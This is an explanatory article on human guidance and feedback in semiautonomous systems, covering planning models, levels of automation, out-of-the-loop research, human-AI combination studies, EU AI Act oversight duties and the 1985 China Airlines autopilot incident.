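# Human guidance and feedback in semiautonomous systems

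## What a semiautonomous system is

A semiautonomous system is a machine or computer program that does part of a task alone and depends on a person for the rest. The Roomba, a robot vacuum, is a simple example. It can clean a room without help, but it needs a person to free it if it gets stuck in a tight corner or to carry it upstairs, and a technician to repair it if a sensor fails. In each case, cleaning stops until someone helps. Other examples include cars that drive themselves on some roads and return control to the driver on others, robotaxis that send questions to remote workers, and software agents that wait for approval before deleting a file.

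No single definition of a semiautonomous system is generally accepted. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) offers a workable one, which counts a system as semiautonomous if it can operate alone under some conditions but may need a person to intervene before it can reach its goal. Zilberstein means systems in which control routinely passes between person and machine, which excludes accident-prevention devices that briefly take over a car when a crash is near.

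People can help a machine for different reasons. They may observe or interpret the situation better than it does. Sebastian Thrun, who led the early work on Google's self-driving car, said in 2012 that such cars could not yet reliably handle a police officer signalling traffic to stop, or a plastic bag blowing across the road, which a driver can ignore. People can also do things that the machine cannot, such as climbing stairs. Some tasks are possible for both, but people do them better. Zilberstein gives the example of removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

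Since the definition refers to a goal, the same machine can be autonomous for one task and semiautonomous for another. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's competition for driverless cars. Some cars could follow a road but failed the course because they could not deal with traffic. They were still fully autonomous at following an empty road. On this view, autonomy depends on the machine, the task and the situation, so the label "semiautonomous" means little without a named task.

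The word "autonomy" has two senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of NASA's early Mars rovers, which could do more alone than NASA allowed. A large team of engineers directed them closely because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. So a system may be semiautonomous because it lacks an ability or because people don't permit it to act alone, and better engineering directly fixes only the lack of ability.

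### Plans with and without a person

Zilberstein works on automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program computes actions that should lead from the current state to a goal. He sorts semiautonomous systems by whether their planning takes people into account.

A type I system plans as if it were the only actor in the world. A Roomba may not represent the fact that a person could carry it upstairs, so its plans cannot include the upper floor. The Curiosity rover on Mars is far more complex, but it is also type I. When it detects too much wheel resistance or certain other irregularities, it stops, sends its status to Earth and waits while engineers assess the situation and write a new plan. The rover cannot compute whether it can still reach its goal, because that depends on what the engineers can do, and its model of the world does not include them.

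Waiting is useful only in a state from which the machine can still reach its goal, with a person's help where necessary. Zilberstein calls such a state live. A dead end is a state from which the machine cannot reach its goal even with help. Curiosity's safe mode is meant to keep the rover in a live state by keeping its battery charged and maintaining contact with the control centre. A rover that has drained its battery and cannot recharge has reached a dead end. A type I system cannot guarantee through its own planning that it will avoid dead ends, though its designer can sometimes show that it will, using knowledge the machine lacks.

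A type II system plans using a model of what people can do. A type II Roomba might text its owner a request to be moved to the second floor, then wait. Its plan now includes an action that somebody else performs, and the outcome of that action is uncertain. The owner may be busy or tired, needs time to switch from another activity, may make a mistake, and may improve with practice. Zilberstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet developed effective general frameworks for representing these factors.

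Zilberstein distinguishes strong from weak type II systems by how they cope when the person is slow or wrong. A type II system is strong if, assuming the person always responds eventually, it always stays in a safe state, which is one it can hold while it waits and from which it can still reach the goal. Otherwise it is weak. To be strong, a system needs idle actions, which let time pass without making matters worse, and it must be able to override a human command that would lead to a dead end. A rover has many idle actions because it can stand still, but a car at speed in dense traffic has very few. Zilberstein warns that a driver who gets too little time is unlikely to understand the situation well enough to make an informed decision.

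Overriding people is harder to accept than waiting for them. For *Robot, Take the Joystick* (2023), Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals. One described a company that let people abort its system's operations to increase their trust in it, but admitted that an abort at the wrong moment could raise the risk. A strong system would refuse such an abort if it led to a dead end, so its operators would have a stop button that does not always stop the machine. The refusal would also be only as good as the machine's model. Strength depends on assumptions about people, so a system that is strong if help arrives within an hour may be weak if help takes a day.

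To build strong systems, Zilberstein proposes a planner that first looks for plans that keep the machine in live states, and only then tries to lower the cost of reaching the goal. The planner often has to act before it has worked out every possible course of events. He hypothesizes, but does not test in the paper, that a fairly small partial plan can often cover everything that matters for safety even when it does not reach the goal.

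### The control loop and the person's place in it

Planning depends on a simpler mechanism, the control loop. A loop has a desired state, a measured state and an action that depends on the difference between them. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees measures 18, it switches on the heating, keeps measuring, and switches the heating off when the temperature reaches 20. If *r* is the desired value and *y*(*t*) is the measured value at time *t*, the error is *e*(*t*) = *r* − *y*(*t*). The controller picks actions that bring the error towards zero and can correct them after each new measurement. A car that keeps to its lane does the same with its position on the road.

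A person can stand in different relations to this cycle:

- With a human in the loop, the system cannot take certain steps until a person has acted or decided. A software agent that drafts an email and sends it only after approval works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the machine completes the cycle by itself while a person watches and can step in, either by changing the desired state or by taking over the action. A driver who supervises a lane-keeping system is on the loop.
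- A supervisor is out of the loop when he or she no longer knows the system's state well enough to step in effectively.

"Out of the loop" describes a person's condition, whereas the other two terms describe a design. A driver can be out of the loop even when the system is designed to keep them on it. This risk comes with jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do, as the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes them.

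Many semiautonomous systems contain more than one loop. In supervisory control, a computer controls the machine through a fast inner loop, and a person guides it through a slow outer loop by reading reports and sending new instructions. This suits machines that are far away. A rover on Mars corrects its own steering, so the delay in radio signals limits how often engineers can assign it a task but does not disrupt the steering. If the delay is long enough, the person cannot guide the machine at all during an operation. A professional in the study by Smith and colleagues described a mission with a lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so the machine has to do everything itself.

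Guidance goes from person to machine and consists of goals, limits, answers, corrections and commands. Feedback goes from machine to person and concerns the machine's state, actions, intentions, certainty and limits. In machine learning, "human feedback" usually means the ratings people use to train a model, which go from person to machine instead. The interface is everything that carries guidance or feedback, such as displays, sounds, forces on a control, text and speech.

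Guidance can enter the loop at different points. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that the roboticist Fong built in 2001 to navigate with occasional human help. It could send its user a question about perception, such as "Are these rocks?", or about a decision, such as "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot's software decided. The user's answer was guidance, and the feedback the user received limited how good that guidance could be, since a user who could not see the objects could not tell whether they were rocks.

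### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for how much of the work a machine does comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that already discussed "semiautonomous systems". The scale has ten levels in the condensed form that later authors usually print. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The computer suggests one option (level 4), carries out its suggestion if the person approves (level 5), allows the person a limited time to veto (level 6), or acts and then informs the person (level 7). The step from level 5 to level 6 moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, because the computer now acts unless the person vetoes it.

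A single number does not show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For instance, a collision warning in a car acquires and analyses information automatically but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do and can create new needs for coordination, rather than simply taking work away.

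Levels are useful to experimenters, who can vary them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports work of this kind on a dynamic control task, part of a line of research that treats intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. The scale has been less useful to designers. Sheridan and Verplank's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues noted in 2011, but later authors applied it to whole jobs with many people and machines. The levels also do not form a true order. Selecting an option looks like more autonomy than listing the options, but a computer's filtering of the list may matter more than the final choice if the person has no other way to learn what the options are.

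Others doubt the scale for different reasons. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon its debate over levels. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force reasoned that a mission consists of many changing functions, some running at the same time, and that the division of labour between person and computer can differ for each. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 criticism that methods for dividing work between people and machines presumed large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design.

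### What person and machine need from each other

The objection that matters most for interface design is that a level does not show what person and machine need from each other. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this with a slightly altered version of Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, in which the computer selects an action, informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, and reports afterwards only on request. They broke the activity into steps and listed the needs on each side. In simplified form:

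| Step | What the person needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| List the options | Its status and availability | A request |
| Select an action | The options, their ranking and the factors that bear on the choice | A request and the person's preferences |
| Start the action | A proposal, the reasoning behind it and a level of confidence | Approval and any constraints |
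| Report | The state of the action and the surroundings, and progress so far | What to report, when, how and to whom |

The exercise reveals gaps in the original scheme. A person who can stop an action "in plenty of time" must be watching while the computer works and must have some means of stopping it, yet the scheme contains no stop function. The exercise also shows what can be lost when a design changes. Suppose a designer lets the computer go straight from listing options to selecting one, with no request from the person. The level of autonomy rises, but the person no longer sees the options and loses an opportunity to direct the choice, so the whole system loses whatever the person's judgement would have added.

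Johnson and colleagues (2014) turn this into a design method. They use "interdependence" to mean the relationships through which people and machines manage their need for each other. Interdependence is hard when the task cannot go ahead without help. For example, a robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. It is soft when help is optional but improves the result, as when a person confirms that an object is a coffee mug because the robot does not always recognise one. The designer lists the capacities that each subtask requires, then rates how well each party could perform it and how much the other could assist. Where one party is unreliable and the other could make up for it, the interface might support that relationship.

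Each such relationship creates new needs. A guide dog provides navigation for a blind person, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog leads. Adding a human supervisor to a machine likewise creates a need for displays, controls and the supervisor's time.

To say what the interface must provide, Johnson and colleagues use three requirements, each of which applies to both parties:

- Observability means that each party can perceive and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings.
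- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning its own.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, through commands but also through suggestions and warnings.

A 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen examined a science team that worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to resolve problems. They were also puzzled by some of its decisions and had no authority over actions that the robot alone controlled.

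The evidence for the method as a whole is weaker than the case for its concepts. Johnson and colleagues used it in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, where 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks. The teams differed in their programmers and software as well as their design method, so the results cannot show how much the method contributed.

Johnson and colleagues want only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the designer has chosen, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The owner of a stuck Roomba needs to know that it is stuck and where it is, but does not need a record of its wheel speeds.

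## Why a person is still needed, and why supervising is hard

The case for keeping a person in or on the loop rests on three premises:

- The machine will meet situations that it cannot handle.
- A person can handle some of those situations.
- The person will be able to do so at the moment of need.

The person protects the system only if all three conditions hold. Suppose a machine meets 100 situations that it cannot handle, and an alert, well-informed supervisor could resolve 90 of them. A supervisor who is alert and well informed only half the time will resolve about 45. A person who can correct the machine when it is wrong can also override it when it is right, and the argument omits this risk.

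Engineers can test a machine's limits and a person's abilities, but a person's readiness is harder to establish. A test subject who knows that something is about to go wrong is already paying attention, whereas a supervisor may have stopped paying attention by the tenth uneventful hour.

### What people contribute

Zilberstein credits people with advantages in seeing, acting and competence, but each depends on certain conditions. A remote worker looking through a robotaxi's cameras may understand a police officer's gesture that the software cannot interpret, but can see only what the cameras show. A Roomba's owner can carry it upstairs only when at home. Competence depends on practice, which automation tends to take away.

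Several predictions of when machines would overcome their limits have proved too early. Zilberstein recalls that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that self-driving cars would be available to everyone within five years. In a 2014 talk, *The Human Side of Automation*, the design researcher Donald Norman argued that engineers had already automated a very high percentage of driving situations, but that the last few percent contained the hardest ones.

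*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) collected manufacturers' reports to California on "disengagements", when a test car stopped driving itself and a person took over. Google's cars, later Waymo's, averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. Mercedes-Benz's averaged 4.5 miles in 2017. Those figures are now out of date, and some robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but they still send questions to remote workers.

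Even if the machine could handle every situation, a person would still be needed to set its goals, because better sensors could not detect what those goals should be. A car can calculate the fastest route, but its passenger decides whether arriving late is better than driving through a storm. Norman wanted people to keep such choices, including where to go and how fast to travel, and to leave precise steering and braking to the machine.

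Cost and public opinion also keep people involved. Automating a rarely used part of a process may cost a company more than the product is worth, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous system that has no human component. Others want a person to answer for the outcome, but someone can be formally responsible without being able to change what the machine does.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known challenge to the assumption that the person will be ready. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers keep quantities such as temperature and pressure near their targets. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect.

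One irony is that a designer who tries to remove operators because he or she thinks they are unreliable still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for doing them. Usually the operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the difficult parts harder.

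Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill decays without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent months watching an automated process may control it like an inexperienced operator. Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action and, if it looks wrong, cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was poor. The extra corrections add to the workload. Something has probably gone wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

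Knowledge also decays when people don't use it often. People come to understand a process by acting on it and observing the results, and classroom teaching without practice leaves them with facts they can neither organise nor remember well. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

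Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They built up a set of predictions and decisions to use later, rather than a list of readings. An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm has had no time to do this and has to decide with very little information.

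Monitoring is hard to sustain. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance research, in which people watch for rare events, that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

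The half-hour limit applies to monitoring something where almost nothing happens, so it does not rule out every kind of supervision. A driver in busy traffic has plenty to look at. But if the car handles traffic well for hundreds of hours, its failures are as rare as the events in a vigilance experiment, and the driver may watch the traffic without checking how the car is driving.

#### Checking a better decision-maker

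Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an operator who must monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". If the rules for a decision are fully specified, a computer can apply them faster than the operator, to more variables and with more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following the rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. But the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this work, so when the two disagree, there is no obvious reason to prefer the operator.

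Her argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information and the same goal, and weaker when the person has information that the computer lacks. Someone who can see that a bridge has collapsed can reject a route across it without recalculating the route. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. A person may be unable to write a good timetable but still notice that it puts one employee in two places at once. A supervisor can therefore be useful without being better than the machine overall, provided the interface shows the facts needed to spot such mistakes.

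Bainbridge concluded that if an operator must follow each decision in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even when faster methods exist. The system then loses some of the efficiency that justified using the computer. Checking can also make the operator's work harder. Bainbridge described a 1980 experiment in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer's.

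Automation can also hide the fault the operator is supposed to find. A controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, so the operator learns of the leak only when it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own corrections for unusual changes and to make their failures obvious.

#### Keeping operators able to act

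Bainbridge proposed remedies that depend on how much time there is to respond to a failure. Where shutting down is cheap and simple, it should be automatic. Where the process can run unattended for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between these cases, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are almost automatic.

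She suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, if that is unrealistic, by practising on simulators. But nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training must also teach general problem-solving strategies. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

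### From control rooms to cars

Norman argued that drivers are in a worse position than Bainbridge's operators, who were professionals in a control room. Airline pilots can have several minutes to diagnose a problem, because the plane may be six miles up when trouble starts, and many train in simulators every six months. A driver may have one or two seconds, and a car at 60 miles per hour covers about 90 feet each second. Few drivers have any emergency training after their licence test. Norman blamed the practice of automating what designers can and leaving the rest to people. He also argued that poor feedback, rather than automation itself, is at fault.

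In *History and future of human-automation interaction*, Janssen, Donker and colleagues reviewed five decades of articles in one journal and found growing interest in systems for people without professional training. A partly automated car is one such system, and its untrained user supervises a moving machine in a task where errors can kill. An earlier review they cite found that drivers with assistance systems were more likely to do things unrelated to driving, which reduced their situation awareness and slowed their responses to alerts.

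Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some researchers found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving. Drivers have less freedom to do other things when a system requires constant attention than when it lets them look away, and individual drivers use that freedom differently. How much warning a driver needs depends on how the car hands back control.

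### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from industrial experience and from research on skill and attention. Later experimenters measured the problem directly by giving people an automated task, making the automation fail, and observing how well they recovered.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions, and varied how much control the participants kept. Then the expert system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept some control lost less awareness than those who had kept none. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to work out where the obstacles are, but can accept a program's choice without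 doing so.

One small experiment cannot show how general the effect is. In 2014, four human-factors researchers published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the machine took on later stages of the work, such as deciding, or did more within a stage. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

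| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was thus associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a failure. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris was among the clearest cases: more automation correlated with both worse performance after a failure and lower situation awareness (tau of −0.84 for each). In the 1999 study of a dynamic control task, however, thirty people worked through several automation failures, and both their situation awareness and their workload were higher with more automation. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five showed a loss with more automation, three showed no real effect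 and one showed a gain.

The researchers also looked for a point at which the losses grow. They selected six experiments in which some participants received only information or analysis, while others had a machine that also chose the action. The average tau for performance after failure was −0.90. This suggests that people stay better prepared if they still choose the action, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so the average is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers also found no support for the idea that a medium degree of automation brings the benefits without the losses.

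In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning, commenting on this research, doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from their parts. If they are right, the experiments show that supervisors can fall out of the loop and suggest why, but a designer cannot use them to predict how often it will happen in a particular control room.

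### The automation conundrum

Endsley later stated the problem more generally in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Her automation conundrum is that the more autonomous, reliable and robust a system is, the less situation awareness its operators have and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. Engineers aim for reliability, but it gives supervisors good reason to pay attention to other things.

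Better automation can still reduce accidents despite the conundrum, because the number of uncorrected failures depends on both how often the system fails and how often the supervisor misses a failure. If the system fails *f* times in a given period and the supervisor misses a share *m* of those failures, *f* × *m* go uncorrected. Suppose a system fails 10 times in a period and its supervisor misses 10 percent of the failures, so one goes uncorrected. A better version fails once in the same period, but its supervisor has become inattentive and misses half of the failures, so an average of 0.5 go uncorrected. Uncorrected failures have halved, but a designer who assumed the supervisor was as alert as before would have expected a tenfold reduction. If *m* had instead risen from 5 percent to 80 percent, the average would have increased from 0.5 to 0.8.

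Which case applies depends on the system and can't be determined from the conundrum alone. Norman expected automated cars to reduce accidents, injuries and deaths, but feared that the remaining accidents would be large. Designers can also try to keep *m* low. Endsley's proposals include interfaces that make it easy to notice the automation's state and predict its next actions.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

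A harder question is whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, even when the person is awake, informed and involved in every decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, of an AI system alone and of the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

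On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation interested only in the measured performance would have done better to use the stronger of the two by itself.

Much depended on which one was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, combining them brought a further gain (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, combining them caused a loss compared with the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy:

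| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. People who are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good basis for overruling a system that is right 73 percent of the time. This resembles Bainbridge's impossible task, although the participants weren't monitoring a control room and hadn't lost a skill they once had.

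The experiments predate today's AI models, so the averages do not describe current systems. The division between the two cases may matter more than the averages. If it still holds, each time a machine becomes better than people at a task, human review of its decisions could start to worsen results instead of improving them, unless the people bring something the machine lacks.

#### Objections to the pessimistic reading

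These experiments bear most directly on semiautonomous systems in which help is optional, where the machine could finish by itself and a person reviews its choices. Vaccaro and colleagues needed separate scores for the person and the AI, so they could include only tasks that each could do alone. They point out that this leaves out tasks that one or both can do only with the other's help. A stuck Roomba, for example, leaves the floor half cleaned unless someone frees it, and the hotel-review findings don't suggest that its owner should leave it stuck.

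In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but with so little data it could easily have arisen by chance. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, also showed a small average gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Choices between fixed options showed a loss.

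Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants had little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. A typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any participants who received outcome feedback, meaning they were told the correct answer after each case.

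Human-AI combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when participants received no outcome feedback (*g* = −0.17) and slightly better when they did (*g* = 0.12), but neither estimate differed clearly from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, combinations did worse without feedback (*g* = −0.31) and better with it (*g* = 0.30), though the gain was uncertain. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Otherwise, an explanation may only make an answer more persuasive.

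These comparisons are between experiments that also differed in other ways. No experiment in the set varied outcome feedback alone, and only 24 results combined it with explanations. Berger and colleagues present their finding as a reason to run such experiments. The finding also suggests that very reliable machines are hard to supervise, because people learn where a machine fails by seeing it fail, and a machine that seldom fails gives them few chances to learn. They also learn late when outcomes take months to arrive, as they may after a loan decision.

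### Driving with nobody at the wheel

The safety record of driverless cars is a more practical argument against relying on human supervisors. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the researchers estimated human drivers would have had in the same areas.

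The researchers' employer has an interest in the result of this comparison, and the result depends on how they estimated human crash rates. The comparison also cannot show much about deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about one fatal crash per 95 million miles in 2015, according to Endsley's slides, so even ordinary drivers would be expected to have fewer than one over the distance Waymo's cars had covered.

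Still, the record weakens the claim that a car always needs a person who can take the wheel within seconds, though it does not show that the car needs nobody. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under supervision, and it chose where they would operate. People still help remotely when a car cannot determine how to proceed. If a car can avoid a collision by itself and then stop somewhere safe, a person who takes a minute to understand the situation can still be useful. This design reduces the readiness problem by giving the person more time to respond.

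### Responsibility and blame

Many people want a human in charge even where the machine performs better, because they want somebody to take moral and legal responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this can be unfair to that person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator may absorb the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, despite having had limited control over what happened. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots failed to recover the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they suddenly faced.

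In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may do harm, because an official who nominally reviews each decision makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from the people who chose it. Green recommends that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

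One reply is that removing the operator does not solve the problem of responsibility. Somebody still decides where to use the machine and what goal to give it, and a manufacturer can blame a complicated system as easily as an employee. Another is that Elish and Green's argument applies to people who have a duty to intervene but lack the time, information or authority to do it, and does not show that people can never exercise real control. The argument supports matching responsibility to control, either by giving the supervisor more power or by placing the blame higher up.

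### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for screening job applicants or assessing claims for public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and it names suitable interface tools as part of the design. The oversight must be proportionate to the risks, to how autonomous the system is and to the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

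- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

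These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own rules.

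Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, and the research above shows that most of the abilities it lists are fragile. Even a reviewer who knows about automation bias and has a stop button may lack the facts needed to spot an error or judge when to stop the system. A provider that takes the duty seriously has to find out whether its users can still understand and stop the system after weeks without a problem. Practice and a manageable workload help users keep these abilities, but they are not enough if the interface hides what the system is doing until it needs help.

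## Telling the user what the machine is doing

A supervisor needs feedback from a machine to know when to step in. Bainbridge warned that a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued more generally that automatic equipment usually worked well in normal conditions but gave too little feedback to the people who had to take charge when conditions exceeded its abilities. He blamed this lack of feedback for accidents in high-risk industries that many people at the time attributed to "overautomation".

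Designers should give some of the work back to people if there is too much automation. If the problem is poor feedback, they can keep the automation and improve what it reports.

Norman described a paper mill whose operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel what was happening. They later worked in a soundproof, air-conditioned control room, and their meters did not replace the information they had lost. Norman thought their distance from the machinery would have been acceptable if they had still known its critical states. About 15 years later, he added a note to the web version, *Problem of Automation* (Norman, 1990), saying the essay was still relevant because automation was moving into cars.

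### A failed engine and a fuel leak

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying on autopilot from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left. It could turn the wheel no more than 22.9 degrees and could not use the rudder.

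Norman wrote that the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and that the crew then had too little time to find the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated the accident, and the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a different account of what the crew knew. The flight engineer had told the captain that the engine had failed, and the crew had more than three minutes to respond before they lost control. But the captain did not know how much the autopilot was correcting. The flight recorder shows how the correction grew:

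| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Almost level |
| 10:12:30 | About 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | Still near the limit | Level, and rolling right |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

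Until about 10:14, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, showed level wings or a slight bank to the left. The heading had changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. The wheel showed the growing correction, but the captain did not regularly scan the wheel or have his hands on it. He was concentrating on the aircraft's loss of speed.

At 10:14:50, the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed what was left of the correction. The aircraft rolled right over and dived into cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

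The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor his flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. According to his training manual, pilots in this situation should use the rudder to bring the wheel roughly back to centre and disconnect the autopilot while they steadied the aircraft. The NTSB thought a captain flying by hand would probably have been more alert to the uneven forces, because he would have had to make each correction himself.

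Both the NTSB's remedy and Norman's would have given the captain the missing information. The NTSB's remedy, flying by hand, would have let him feel the correction but taken his attention away from the engine. Norman wanted an autopilot that could report its growing correction while it kept flying. Such a report might have helped during the first three minutes, but the captain might still have missed it. The attitude indicator began to show a bank to the right just before 10:14. It was directly beside the airspeed indicator he was watching, but he did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot.

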